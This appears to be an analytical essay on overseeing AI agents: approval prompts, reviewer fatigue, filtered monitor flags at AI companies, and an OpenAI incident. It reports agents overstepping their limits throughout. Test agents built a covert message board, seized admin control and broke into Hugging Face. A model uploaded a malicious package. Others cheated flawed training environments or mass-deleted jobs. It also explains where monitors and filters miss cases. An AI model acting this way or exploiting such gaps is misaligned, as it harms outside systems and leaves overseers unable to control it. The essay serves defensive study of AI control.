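The second stage avoids about 155 false blocks for each additional harmful action it lets through. A false block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way, so someone protecting a live database might prefer the stricter setting. But auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so 85 false blocks would bring back many of the interruptions.

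OpenAI's version, auto-review, has a separate AI agent judge Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no permission. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

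A 99% approval rate is little evidence of how well a reviewer, human or automated, catches dangerous actions. The refusal rate for dangerous actions is more useful. In tests, auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). OpenAI used synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. It checked for unnecessary refusals by comparing auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved. If some of those users approved requests without checking them, a few of the apparently unnecessary refusals may have been correct.

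OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the tool evaluates only actions for which the agent asks to cross a boundary, and that it should not replace other monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Planting a dangerous command

To find out how often people approve harmful actions, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The totals Anthropic reports imply this breakdown:

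| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their approval would multiply the odds that an action is harmful by 0.89 (86.4% divided by 97%), close to the ratio of 1 that results from approving every prompt. The classifier's approval would multiply the odds by about 0.11.

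Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%, because they caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used clearly dangerous commands, which leave little doubt about what the user would have wanted.

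Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

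People can catch more than 13.6% of unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 agent actions each. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 92% of the safe actions and 55% of the unsafe ones, so they caught 45% of the unsafe ones. However, they knew that their job was to review actions, and half of the actions they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe action in a whole session.

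Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps to the prompt also helped, reducing approvals of unsafe actions to 32.5%. A layout that connected those steps to the result of the proposed action reduced them to 24%, though the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. The volunteers also became more reluctant to approve safe actions, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the best layout, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. Over the 1,000 prompts in the example, switching from the conventional prompt to that layout would stop about 1.5 more harmful actions, but it would also block 59 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of decision time.

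### When more prompts make a system less safe

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness could explain the drop. Unless Anthropic chose at random when each command appeared, some of the drop could also occur because careless testers click faster, reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and so make up more of the later group.

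Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if reviewers do tire. A guard scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance that they catch a dangerous action, depends on how many they have already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th action and to a fifth from the 65th onwards.

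Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately including many hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scored the actions that simple rules could not settle. Turan then varied the threshold and counted how many dangerous actions the guard allowed or the tired reviewer approved.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if all are escalated |
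|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions makes the system safer up to a point, because the reviewer catches danger that the guard would have allowed. Past that point, the extra prompts mostly use up attention that the reviewer needs for other actions. Turan weights a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so a calculation that ignored fatigue would result in escalating nearly every action.

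Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's paper were dangerous. When harm is rare, the same formula favours sending the user a much smaller share of actions. Suppose the user has a capacity of 25 and the harmful actions are spread evenly through 1,000 prompts. A user who reviewed all 1,000 would catch about 1.2 of the 5 harmful actions, because they would review nearly all of the prompts at the lowest reliability. If a filter sent the user only 50 prompts, including 4 of the harmful ones, the user would catch about 3.5.

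The rise and fall in safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. Turan did not fit the model to data on real reviewers, and assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, that breaks don't help, and that only the number of prompts matters. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had AI models label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately.

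Anthropic's test supports the direction of the effect but not Turan's catch rates. Its testers' best catch rate, 17%, was below the lowest possible rate for Turan's reviewer. At the testers' rates, the user in the example would catch about 0.7 harmful actions by reviewing the 50 filtered prompts and about 0.3 by reviewing all 1,000. Reducing the number of prompts would help, but most harmful actions would still get through.

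Evidence from a shorter task is less encouraging about filtering. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. For another, an AI model allowed 8 of the legitimate actions and passed on the other 10, including all 7 oversteps. Filtering raised the base rate among the prompts from 39% to 70%, but people approved 46% of the oversteps after filtering and 40% without it. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict Turan. It does suggest that people don't automatically become more suspicious when a larger share of the prompts deserves it. (Some of the oversteps, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, may have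 been welcome.)

### Keeping reviewers capable

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond tiredness. A user wants the task finished but also has to guard against the agent's mistakes. The more work the agent does, the less the user knows about what is happening, and in time they may lose the skills needed to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

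Training could make this worse if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, because future agents may learn from tired users to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not measured it. Some of their evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it supports claims about approval prompts less strongly than the studies of actual approvals do.

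Proposed changes involve both the software and the workplace. The software could let users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review a finished group of related actions together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and give the review to someone who does not benefit from the work going ahead. A separate reviewer would remove the conflict between the user's roles as reviewer and beneficiary, but would also take up a second person's time.

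Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers for signs of declining attention, such as fewer refusals. A falling refusal rate has the same weakness as the 97% approval rate, because it could mean that the agent has improved. Their proposal to plant known errors avoids this problem, since the employer knows which actions the reviewer should have refused. They warn that any such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance.

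One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that search engines return results for people to evaluate, while agents take actions that people must authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. But some users seem to be adapting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval and more often interrupt the agent. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of approving each command, which an approval rate would not measure.

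### What the user knows

Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, and Anthropic found that its catch rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. Its main weakness is that it has to infer what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

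*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 81% of all unauthorised actions and 70% of those its classifier evaluated. The researchers caution that these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same ambiguous tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The checkers blocked authorised actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorised the action.

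The checkers lacked the information they needed, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One such rule was that only the user's own files could be deleted. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

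| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the added sentence | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Using a stronger AI model as the checker did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. When the agents themselves received the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 further runs. These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave things out.

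Users may also be reluctant to decide in advance what to allow. A third group in Yan's study could set rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about.

Knowing what they intended also doesn't help users much if the prompt doesn't show what the action will affect. For example, a programmer who wants to cancel only their own jobs can't tell from a job number alone that the job belongs to a colleague.

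The classifier catches clearly dangerous commands more reliably than the typical person in Anthropic's test. In the 1,000-prompt example, it would miss about 0.6 of the 5 harmful actions at the rate from that test, or 0.9 at the March rate, while the testers would miss 4.3. A user who reads every prompt carefully might miss none, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Relying on one classifier also has a disadvantage that its average miss rate doesn't reflect, because everyone who uses it shares its blind spots, while different people are likely to overlook different things.

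The user's attention seems most useful at the start of a task, when they can state the limits once, and later when the classifier cannot determine whether they agreed to something. Auto mode already returns control to the user after repeated blocks. Harmful actions are probably much more common at that point than at ordinary prompts, but a user who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts may not realise this unless the prompt includes this information.

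## Monitor flags inside AI companies

An approval prompt stops a coding agent before it acts. AI companies also check what their own agents have already done, but they run too many for people to read every case. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research.

This checking is part of AI control, which means deploying an AI system so that it cannot do serious harm even if it is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Companies that practise AI control treat the agent as a possible insider threat. They restrict its access, monitor it and use human checks in case its training has failed.

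The evaluator METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working without people's knowledge, and plausibly had a reason to do so.

### From a flag to a reader

A monitor, usually another AI model, reads transcripts of agents' sessions and flags suspicious ones. A second program then removes flags that look like familiar kinds of false alarm. An AI model summarises the remaining flags, and people read the transcripts that look most worrying and decide what to do.

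Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a chain of automated and human review. For one of the company's two monitors, the automated filter removed 95% of the flags. Researchers who specialise in AI control read about 50 transcripts a week and report anything strange on the company's internal messaging system. Staff then decide how much effort to spend on it. They may undo the damage, look for similar cases, patch the monitors or change how the company trains its models. They are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a serious incident.

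The people who review transcripts usually see them within a week, which is too late to prevent the actions recorded in them. Monitoring and review therefore protect mainly against harm that staff can still undo.

Pistillo and colleagues combined figures from two later Anthropic documents. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

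Pistillo and colleagues infer that 1 to 10 in every 100,000 of OpenAI's internal coding transcripts (0.001% to 0.01%) were escalated for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the companies may be counting different things, because a person does not necessarily read every escalated transcript.

### One case in a million

Nobody knows how often these agents seriously misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that one transcript in a million contains serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts would then include 50 to 100 such cases. Even if the monitors flagged every one, these cases would make up only 0.05% to 0.1% of the 100,000 flags. Someone who read 50 random flags each week would find a real case about once every 20 to 40 weeks.

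Before filtering, the odds that a flag is real are between 1 to 1,999 and 1 to 999. For half of the 50 transcripts people read to be real cases, the filter and summaries have to raise those odds to even, which takes a likelihood ratio between about 1,000 and 2,000. The detector in the first section's example had a ratio of 90.

Even then, the readers would see only 25 of the 50 to 100 real cases. If there were 100, no filter could get more than half of them read, because there are only 50 places.

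A ratio this high may be achievable. Anthropic took five transcripts of agent attacks that staff had simulated in an internal exercise and hid them in a day's traffic. The second stage surfaced four. If it surfaced real cases at the same rate, 40 to 80 of the hypothetical 50 to 100 would reach reviewers each week, and most of what they read would be real. But four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%, and staged attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic did not run a similar test for its other monitor. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases the new versions remove.

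One real search involved a much lower base rate than one in a million. After models had reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. These included four incidents, so about one flag in 2.3 million was correct. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

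Misbehaviour is far more common in some kinds of work than in others. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that three intrusions into real websites, among 141,006 test runs, went unnoticed until a retrospective review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 times on several models. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets.

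| Setting | Cases found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| UK hacking challenge, safeguards removed | 10 in 122 runs | 8% |
| Anthropic's reviewed test runs | 3 in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

These counts include only the cases that someone found, and they don't all use the same definition of misbehaviour. Still, they differ enough to change how likely a flag is to be right. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 500 would be about 98% likely to be right in the first setting, about 1% likely in the second, and almost certainly wrong in the third. It would therefore help readers more to know what kind of work a transcript comes from, and how often misbehaviour has been found in such work, than to know the average for the whole company.

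### What counts as misbehaviour

The calculation also depends on how serious an act must be to count as misbehaviour. The table below uses invented frequencies. It assumes 100 million transcripts and 100,000 flags a week, and a monitor that flags every case of misbehaviour.

| What counts | Assumed frequency | Cases a week | Precision of flags | Likelihood ratio needed for half of those read to be real |
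|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious sabotage | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Reckless acts that do real damage | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | about 100 |
| Any breach of the user's instructions | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 | 50% | 1 |

With the broadest definition, people could read 50 randomly chosen flags and find that half were correct. A company could then truthfully report a precision of 50%, even if only one flag in 1,000 concerned sabotage. The people reading the flags would learn from experience how common minor breaches are, but almost nothing about sabotage, because it is 500 times rarer.

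Whether a filter has made a mistake can also depend on what it is meant to catch. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. A monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it emphasises the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Dropping the two accidents was correct if the chain exists to find sabotage, but the model had clearly acted against users' wishes, and Anthropic says it would like the chain to surface such cases.

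A flag can also correctly identify dangerous material when there is no misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search through conversations between contractors and Claude. An AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for harmful biological content, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. According to ai.rud.is, only 62 did not come from red-teaming, in which people test safeguards by trying to break them, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in those. The flagged transcripts contained people's requests rather than agents' actions, but companies also run many tests in which agents are meant to misbehave. A filter that recognises such tests can remove many flags with little effort, as long as nobody can pass off real misuse as a test.

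### Choosing the threshold by capacity

The rule in the first section sets a threshold by comparing the harm of the two errors. Here a false alarm wastes one reading. If missing a serious case is 10,000 times as bad as a wasted reading, a person should read any flag with more than about a 0.01% chance of being real. The average flag in the one-in-a-million example has a 0.05% to 0.1% chance of being real, so people should read all 100,000. At half an hour each, this would take 50,000 hours a week, which is the work of about 1,250 full-time readers.

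If a company can review only about 50 transcripts a week, its reviewers start with the most suspicious and stop when they run out of time, however suspicious the next one is. If the 51st transcript has a 10% chance of showing real misbehaviour, leaving it unread makes sense only if missing a real case is less than nine times as bad as reading a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for sabotage. U.S. Bank similarly capped its money-laundering alerts.

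A capacity limit keeps the workload steady and gives readers time to study each transcript properly. A reader can do this with 50 transcripts but would probably start to skim with thousands. A company that finds the limit too strict can hire more readers or improve the filter. To judge whether it is too strict, the company needs to know roughly what the first unread cases contain, which it can learn by occasionally reading past the cut-off.

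The limit on how many flagged transcripts people can review causes more trouble when flags surge, because the score needed for review rises just when more may be going wrong. Suppose a faulty tool makes hundreds of agents behave alarmingly, and 200 of their transcripts go to the top of the list. An unrelated case of sabotage that would have ranked 30th now ranks 230th, and nobody reads it that week.

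Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all. But in an ordinary week Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times as many flags as this incident would, so the backlog would build up only if the 5,000 got past the filter. Readers could also work faster in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, and reading a few transcripts might be enough to explain thousands of flags with the same cause. Grouping related flags and reserving some reviews for unrelated ones would reduce the risk that one incident crowds out other flags.

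Even when a person reviews a flag quickly, the response can be slow. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

### Ranking the false alarms

If people can read only a few flags, the order of the queue matters a lot. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tried to improve that order without asking anyone to label flags first. They used two benchmark collections of agent transcripts and several existing monitors, in four combinations that produced 510 flags. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the flags were false, depending on the combination. True and false flags received similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

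Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier on known examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. In this study, the "positive" class is safe behaviour. The known examples are safe transcripts that the monitor let through, and the unlabelled mixture is the set of flagged transcripts, some of which are safe.

The difficulty is that the known examples are unrepresentative. The monitor let them through, whereas the safe transcripts that the researchers wanted to find are precisely those it flagged. A classifier that simply learned to tell the two sets apart would reproduce the monitor's mistakes. The researchers dealt with this in several steps:

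- They adjusted the representations of the known safe transcripts towards the boundary between unflagged and flagged ones, so that the comparison was closer to the cases they wanted to find.
- They reduced the training pressure to rank a flagged transcript as unsafe when it might plausibly be a false alarm.
- They trained several classifiers separately, because each produced a somewhat different order, and then taught a single classifier to follow the median ranking.
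- They refined that ranking using similarities among the flagged transcripts and between them and known safe ones.

The result is a queue with the likeliest false alarms first. The original flags stay in place, and people decide which to dismiss.

The method's average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.64. A perfect order would score 1, and a random order would score about the same as the share of false alarms, here 0.39 to 0.58. The method beat eight other positive-unlabeled methods by 5 to 17 percentage points. Reviewers who read only the first 5% of the queue would find a third more false alarms than with the best of those eight. But 5% of 510 flags is about 25, so the gain is only a few flags.

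This is a useful improvement on a hard problem, but it doesn't show that the method would work for a company with very rare misbehaviour. If 99.9% of flags are false, finding false ones is easy. The company needs the real ones to end up together at the far end of the queue, but the main results measure how well the method finds safe transcripts at the front. Because the method learns from transcripts that the monitor accepted, it could also give a low priority to a harmful session that closely resembles ordinary work.

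### How good are the human readers?

No company has published the accuracy of the people who read flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted problems to test the software that reviews agents' actions, but Pistillo's team could find no comparable test of human readers. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human-review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

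The experiments on machine advice suggest that readers could trust a flag too much or too little. Someone who knows that a transcript is one of 50 selected from millions may assume it is serious, while someone who has seen months of false alarms may expect another. An AI-written summary gives readers a view of the case before they have formed their own. It is also based on the same transcript as the flag, so a worrying summary is not an independent reason for concern.

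An agent's own explanation can also mislead readers into thinking its actions were innocent. In one of the test incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the transcript that the internet was real. When researchers altered the transcript to make this more obvious, the model still took offensive actions.

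The clearest evidence of reviewers making mistakes involves a different kind of flag, one placed on training environments, the practice tasks AI companies use to train models. Some of these tasks have flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them. When it stopped to overhaul the system in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

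Flawed environments were so common that the base rate gave the reviewers little reason to expect a false alarm. Their mistakes could also have had serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its test system and attacked other computers. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic has not said how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing one.

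A company might try to measure missed cases by having people read a random sample of the flags that the filter removed, as banks do when they test below an alert threshold. This works for common problems. If 5% of the removed flags were important, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If a problem were present in only 0.1% of the removed flags, the same sample would contain no examples of it 95% of the time. People would have to read about 3,000 removed flags, which would take more than a year at the present rate, to have a 95% chance of finding one. A company can learn much more from planted cases, because it knows how many it planted.

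### Is filtering the only workable design?

One reason to filter transcripts in layers is that no company will hire over a thousand people to read them when nearly all are harmless. During Mythos Preview's deployment inside Anthropic, the chain of filters also found several of the most important dangerous actions, as well as several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted serious harm would probably do so more than once, and that the company could respond after catching it once. If the chain catches a quarter of attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts.

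Anthropic supports this with a calculation. If a model attempts harm with the same probability at each of many opportunities, the chance that it does so exactly once is at most about 37%. But the remaining 63% includes cases where the model never attempts harm. At the rate that makes exactly one attempt most likely, an average of one, a model that makes one attempt will make another only about 42% of the time. The argument is much stronger when misbehaviour is more frequent, since with an average of five attempts the figure rises to 97%.

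Critics object that readers can't see what the filter removed, so a quiet week may mean either that nothing happened or that the filter removed real incidents. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents, since Anthropic uses Claude models for both. thezvi doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company did not notice the three intrusions when they happened.

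The disagreement depends largely on whether the misses are independent. Repeated attempts make detection more likely if each one has its own chance of reaching a reader, but not if the filter removes every case of a certain kind. The two mass deletions suggest this can happen, since the same emphasis on other dangers probably explains both. Filtering is still necessary at this scale, but a company cannot assume that ten cases of the same kind give it ten separate chances of detection.

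Filtering also can't help with unmonitored activity. ai.rud.is describes another incident at Anthropic, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the agent nor any of the helper agents it started was monitored. One helper deleted many jobs, and staff learned about it only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. The company has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

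## The OpenAI security alert of June 2026

On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Staff traced it to AI agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The flag was correct, and staff correctly identified the source of the activity but misjudged how serious it was.

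### What security staff normally see

Security teams call their flags alerts, and very few alerts point to a successful attack. Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, with a first version in 1999), using the example of a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The network has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in 10 records. If the software checks the records in groups of ten, only two of the 100,000 groups it judges each day show an intrusion.

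| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | about two-thirds |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last row uses the example detector from the first section. The detector in the top row needs a likelihood ratio of 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct.

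Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, and to ignore it even when they had time to investigate every alert. He had no experiments on security teams, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The air traffic controllers described earlier coped better with false alarms, perhaps because they could see the aircraft for themselves.

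Alerts at a real security team had even lower precision than most of Axelsson's examples. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Those attacks numbered only 11 but produced more than 10,000 alerts, because a single attack can set off over a thousand. Staff therefore had many chances to notice some of the attacks, but they could not have detected four of the 11 from the network alerts. The centre runs an unusually open network, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

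In most of the other alerts, the software correctly detected what it was looking for. About 49% were "benign triggers", where the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation had decided to keep. At least another 27% were real attacks that failed. Precision was therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as correct alerts, and at least 27% if any attempt counts. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) likewise attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

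Reviewing alerts rewards staff for finding a legitimate explanation and closing the alert. Under heavy load, they also take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts or rely too much on a tool's severity scores.

### From late May to July 19

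In the hacking test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the agents' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to cut the agents off from the internet. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
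| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| June 27 | A tool detected port sweeps (probing computers for ways in). Responders traced them to ExploitGym agents using an internal software service as a message board and a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, an alert led responders to find that agents had administrator-level control of that service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on July 7 |
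| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | A tool detected unusual activity involving the service's accounts | Began stopping the tests that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

It is unclear what the team did in late May. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, asserts that OpenAI staff saw the message board more than once and decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. OpenAI says only that a team observed the activity, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

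Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) blames monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test. That explanation fits the days of the break-in, which OpenAI did not discover until a week later. On June 27, however, the monitoring worked and people made the mistake.

### A true flag with an innocent explanation

Hacking agents can be expected to sweep ports, though a sweep would be alarming in most offices. Suppose that agents sweep ports in 90% of the runs in which they go out of bounds (gain access to systems outside their test) and in 60% of the hacking runs in which they don't. A sweep then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The ratio would be 900 if the agents were filling in spreadsheets and swept ports in one harmless run in 1,000. Staff were therefore right to give the sweep itself little weight.

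Axelsson mentions old security advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A hacking test can unintentionally give agents similar cover, because it makes attack-like signals routine.

Tracing the sweep to the test ruled out an outside attacker. But it could not show that the agents had stayed within bounds, because activity by escaped agents would also trace back to the test. The table uses invented figures to show how the probabilities might have changed.

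| Explanation | After the alert | After tracing it to the test | After finding the message board and stepping stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Test agents within bounds | 65% | 93% | 57% |
| Test agents out of bounds | 5% | 7% | 43% |

The discovery that the activity came from a test slightly raises the probability that agents are out of bounds, even though it sounds reassuring, because it rules out one of the alternatives. The last column is based on the assumption that staff would be ten times as likely to find a message board and a stepping stone if agents were out of bounds as if they were not. If the probability that agents are out of bounds is 43%, pausing the test is worthwhile if missing an escape is at least 1.3 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. Even at 7%, a pause is worthwhile if missing an escape is about 13 times as bad.

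The responders may have had reasons to choose a ratio lower than ten. Agents had built the message board with access that OpenAI gave them, so it could have looked like a clever trick rather than a break-in. Hacking tests are also meant partly to reveal unexpected tricks.

Letting a suspicious process continue can be sensible if someone keeps watching it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alert or ignoring them all. Waiting lets staff collect more evidence, but they need to decide in advance what to look for and when to stop waiting. OpenAI does not describe any such plan for the June 27 run.

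AI systems that handle alerts can also be too quick to close them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Even the best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a search for related activity found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean the agent searched in the wrong place. The agents ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it to a person, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

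The researchers then built a system in which one AI agent challenges the proposed decision and another requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs, but few of those escalations were unnecessary because 18% of the alerts were real attacks. If attacks were as rare as at the Illinois centre, fewer than one escalation in 100 would be correct at the same error rates. Making alerts harder to close is therefore most practical where real problems are fairly common or where an unnecessary escalation does little harm.

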